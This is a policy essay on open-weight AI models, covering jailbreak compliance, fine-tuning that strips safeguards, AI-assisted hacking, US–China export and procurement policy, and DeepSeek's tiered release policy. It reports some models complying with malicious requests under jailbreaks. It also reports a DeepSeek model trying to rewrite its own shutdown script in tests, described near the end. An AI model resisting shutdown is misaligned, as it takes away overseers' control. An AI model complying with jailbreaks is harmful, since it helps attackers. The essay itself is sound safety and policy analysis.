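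A developer can improve on the 64% with better safety training, which would make a model harder to manipulate through prompts. Some open-weight developers have plainly done too little of it. CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2's unaltered safeguards allowed the model to help develop working cyberattacks. Neither result depends on open weights, since a company could sell access to an equally poorly safeguarded model from its own servers.

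No developer has a dependable way to stop people from removing an open-weight model's safeguards. Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access during that time. The delay may have improved the published model's refusals, and it gave the partners a short head start, but it couldn't stop anyone from removing those refusals afterwards.

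Critics of open release sometimes cite evidence of weak safeguards to support the argument about removable ones. R1's poor performance against jailbreaks is a reason for DeepSeek to train its models better. Only the removal experiments support the stronger claim that publishing a capable model leaves a careful developer in much the same position as a careless one. Even then, better refusals would deter casual misuse by people who won't spend $1,200 or look for a modified copy.

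### Attacks outside the laboratory

By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). That is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

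*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that by late November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen.

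Both sides can use that assessment. Open models gave these attackers no new techniques, and those who bought resold access would have had an alternative to open models. But many organisations don't follow good security practice, and cheaper attacks reach more of them, so the marginal risk can be substantial even without new techniques.

How much danger a release adds also depends on how long defenders have had to prepare. Anthropic says that defenders given Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. As that gap shrinks, defenders have less time to repair their software before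 anyone can download a model able to attack it.

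## How R1 changed the argument over US–China competition

Before R1, many people in the American debate over open models assumed that American companies controlled the supply. They reasoned that if those companies kept their best weights private and the government stopped the weights from leaking abroad, the most capable systems would stay on a few companies' servers. The Biden administration took this approach a week before R1 came out, in a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

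R1 made the assumption hard to defend, because a Chinese company had now given away a model about as good as o1. Some observers had expected this. That January, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that Chinese companies were "clearly producing models at AI's frontier, especially in the open-source domain", pointing to Tencent and Alibaba as well as DeepSeek. American companies had not all withheld their models either, since Meta had published its Llama models for years.

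R1 weakened the case for keeping American models private, but by less than some supporters of open release believed. An American company prevents less misuse by keeping its model private if someone else will publish a comparable one anyway. But OpenAI had already announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, so keeping weights private still delayed the spread of the best capabilities by some months.

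### The first responses from OpenAI and Anthropic

In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January 2025, a user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would publish model weights. He replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it wasn't the highest priority. He also expected OpenAI's lead to be smaller than in earlier years. Altman didn't commit OpenAI to anything or discuss whether open weights could be made safe, though people often quote his "wrong side of history" remark as a sign that he had converted to open source.

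Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a different conclusion that same week in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost but not as low as the headlines suggested. He considered this in line with the usual fall in costs. He also argued that cheaper training wouldn't reduce demand for chips, because companies would spend the savings on training better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, most likely in 2026 or 2027. In his view, China's share of the lead would then depend on whether it could get those chips, so he wanted stricter export controls. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so his argument should be read with caution, though it doesn't depend on R1 being a bad model or a stolen one.

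### Competing with American open models

In July 2025 the Trump administration adopted a view close to Altman's. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States therefore needed leading open models built on American values. It proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly.

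OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, on 5 August 2025. The release gave companies an American option for running a capable model on their own machines. The larger of the two models has about 117 billion parameters, and both are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The best argument for answering Chinese open models with American ones is that it gives users a substitute. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and a warning does little for a company with no comparable alternative. The objection is that people can strip the refusals from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one, so a race to publish increases the supply of models without lasting safeguards. Developers also earn little directly from free downloads, which makes it hard to keep paying for frontier training. By November 2026 the approach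 hadn't restored an American lead. The best American open-weight model stood tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in an independent ranking that two congressional committees cited. Congress was still pursuing the approach through a bill that advanced in September, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

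### Controlling chips

Governments can count chips, inspect them and stop them at a border, but they can't do this with model weights that thousands of people have copied. This is the main reason to regulate a model's inputs instead of its finished weights. Chip controls also leave American researchers and companies free to use any published model.

However, the controls can't affect a model that has already been released, and they have had gaps. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first American controls and that Washington didn't ban from sale to China until 2023. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The Commerce Department moved against this on 16 November 2026 with a new rule (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule requires overseas data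 centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users, and it adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Even well-enforced chip controls would slow some kinds of progress more than others. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 got much better at hacking through further training on an existing base model. Such training still requires chips, but it can take far fewer than training a large model from scratch.

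### Limiting the use of Chinese models

Proposals to restrict the models themselves rest on the concern that users can't see everything a model has been trained to do. Compression brought back some of the censorship in *R1 1776*, which showed how hard it is to be sure that a trained behaviour is gone. A company that builds on a Chinese model may inherit other behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and treats them as a growing threat to national security.

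In July 2026 U.S. officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The options included restrictions on government purchasing, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings.

A wider ban would mostly restrict people who obey it. Attackers would keep their copies, while defenders like Hugging Face would lose a useful tool. The ban would also be hard to enforce. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese open-weight models as unavoidable in the global market, and someone who renames and retrains one can pass it on without disclosing its origin.

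### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, made the fullest official case for restrictions. They had begun investigating in April. The Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an inquiry into the models' origins, how developers trained them, whether they involved unauthorised distillation, and whether American open-weight policy offered companies a good enough alternative.

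The committees used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as case studies. They also held closed roundtables and received classified briefings, and their 50-page report has a classified annex. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 pages of the report, found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law.

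The table lists the report's five findings alongside the main evidence for them, as given in the House Homeland Security Committee's foreword and Bot Mutiny's account.

| Finding | Main evidence | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| American companies use Chinese models widely, and much of the use is hard to track | 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository; three case studies | How many downloads became working products |
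| Cost, customisation and performance drive adoption, and America lacks a competitive alternative | An independent ranking; the companies' own explanations | Whether other companies have the same reasons |
| Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models | A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI on distillation by six Chinese developers | How much of the models' ability came from distillation |
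| Beijing uses open weights to make other countries dependent | A State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence"; state investment and subsidised computing | Whether developers publish for that reason, and whether dependence follows |
| The risks are growing | Tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability; research on insecure code | Whether any hidden flaws are deliberate |

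The case studies are much stronger evidence that American companies use Chinese models than that they depend on them. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. It could replace most of them almost immediately, though one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. Switching would be a burden, but a modest one compared with the $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks, which the chairmen cite as a warning.

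DeepSeek also differs from Huawei in that it can't switch off a copy of R1 or start charging for it, because the MIT License has already granted the rights. Dependence could still develop through later versions. The chairmen point out that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

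On security, the chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The finding alone doesn't show whether the cause was sabotage or an accidental side effect of political training. The chairmen also cite breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Barring American companies from using DeepSeek wouldn't have stopped that attacker.

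### Distillation, forbidden and permitted

The chairmen use their strongest language about distillation, writing that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the federal advisory behind this claim, which accuses DeepSeek and five other companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The chairmen add that the companies used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

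This is good reason to think that large-scale distillation took place. It doesn't show that "much" of Chinese progress depends on distillation, which would require comparing models trained with and without the American outputs. In the material published with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned its reasoning by copying examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its web data contained some text generated by those models. Outsiders can't check either account without the training data.

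DeepSeek expressly lets anyone distil R1, while American developers forbid distillation of their models in their terms of service. Each can legally set the rules for its own service. The objection to DeepSeek's alleged distillation of American models is therefore about deception and broken terms, since distillation is an ordinary technique that American companies also use. But DeepSeek's permission makes a remedy much harder. If R1 did gain abilities from American models, anyone can now lawfully pass them on by training another model on R1's answers, and penalties on DeepSeek wouldn't affect those later models.

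American models trained on R1's answers also complicate the report's proposals on origin, because Congress would have to decide whether such models count as Chinese. The 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's models and other components. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) and Bot Mutiny also list an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a bar on using them in federal systems, contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Neither account lists a general ban on private use.

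The committees' evidence best supports the proposals to record models' origins and test them. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. A disclosure rule would have given customers that information, a benefit that doesn't depend on Beijing's motives.

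### What Washington has restricted so far

The US government has restricted its own use of DeepSeek but has not banned private companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, though agencies can request exceptions. The order is dated 24 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October. A December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek in national-security systems, Bot Mutiny reports, citing TechCrunch. Private businesses and individuals can still use the models, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports.

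Most of the order's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service: its servers are in China, it collects personal information, and Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to company systems. These reasons don't apply to weights running on an American machine. But the order also states that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and it covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". On a plain reading, that would include R1 1776 and Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, even where no data leaves the United States.

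Wider measures remain proposals. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban the models of all foreign adversaries from federal systems, was still a bill in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The Commerce Department has considered adding more Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to listed companies. By mid-October it hadn't done so over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Such a listing may achieve less than its supporters hope. Z.ai, which the House report calls Zhipu, is already on the list, but Hugging Face could still download and use its GLM-5.2.

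### Beijing wants openness and control

Chinese policy on open models is less uniform than the House report suggests. The State Council promotes an open-source ecosystem, and the chairmen quote researchers at a state academy who have described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But a Chinese standards body warned in 2025 that open release could help criminals, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control.

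On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and the overseas deployment of restricted models, AsiaOne reported that month. The proposal would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. R1 would presumably be exempt. An unpublished model might not be, which could give Beijing a say before its developer releases the weights.

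### DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for managing severe risks. The company had long said it was committed to open-sourcing its models, and had promised in its explanation of how they work to publish "all model weights" under the MIT License. The new policy keeps the commitment to open weights but makes publication conditional.

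ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will assess cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction. In each area, DeepSeek will compare the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then assign a tier.

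| Tier in a given risk area | Ability compared with other models | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, below the closed frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, mitigation measures, tests without service-side filters, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
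| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek classifies each of four areas separately. A model that beat every closed model at cyberattacks but trailed the best open-weight models in the other three areas would be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else, even if its average score were unremarkable. The L3 rating alone would block publication of the weights unless DeepSeek could show the required margin. DeepSeek could still offer the model through its website, because it approves hosted services separately from weights.

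Real cases would be harder to classify. By CAISI's figures, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking but well behind the best closed models, which would make it L2. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview could support L3. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical thresholds, so the choice of test and comparison model could decide the tier.

The comparison with other open-weight models is a sensible way to apply marginal risk, but it also makes DeepSeek's standard depend on its least cautious competitor. When another company publishes a more dangerous model, the L1 ceiling rises, and DeepSeek can use standard procedures to release a model that previously would have needed committee approval.

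The committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also requires a model's evaluators to be independent of those who manage its release. This oversight is still internal, and the committee will include executives with a commercial interest in releasing models. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove a dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

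### Testing without filters and testing altered weights

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model in all four areas without the filters that run on its servers. This matters because R1 was much less safe without its filters. More recently, about a week before the policy, ChinaTechNews reported that Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, had found a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them.

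Removing the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, but people who download the weights can remove those too. OpenAI tested this risk before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The altered version still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed under its threshold for high risk in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI relied on these results when it decided to release the weights.

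In that test, OpenAI examined what a capable person could turn the weights into, though it was judging its own model and a later attacker might have better training methods. ChinaTechNews, TechNode and Yicai Global describe no equivalent step in DeepSeek's policy, only tests without the service's safeguards. Unless DeepSeek adds such a step in practice, it will be measuring the model as published, even though its own researchers have warned about fine-tuning.

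The omission matters more because DeepSeek considers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the policy distinguishes a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to from one that does so readily. That distinction is reasonable for a hosted service, but it offers much less reassurance for published weights, because fine-tuning can change a model's inclinations.

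Outsiders will also have trouble checking the most consequential decisions. For an L3 model, DeepSeek must keep a written internal record of the safety margin, but it has not committed to publishing the full analysis. Its model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it released the weights. A reader could learn from a card that DeepSeek considered the margin sufficient without learning how large it was or whether a few hours of fine-tuning would eliminate it.
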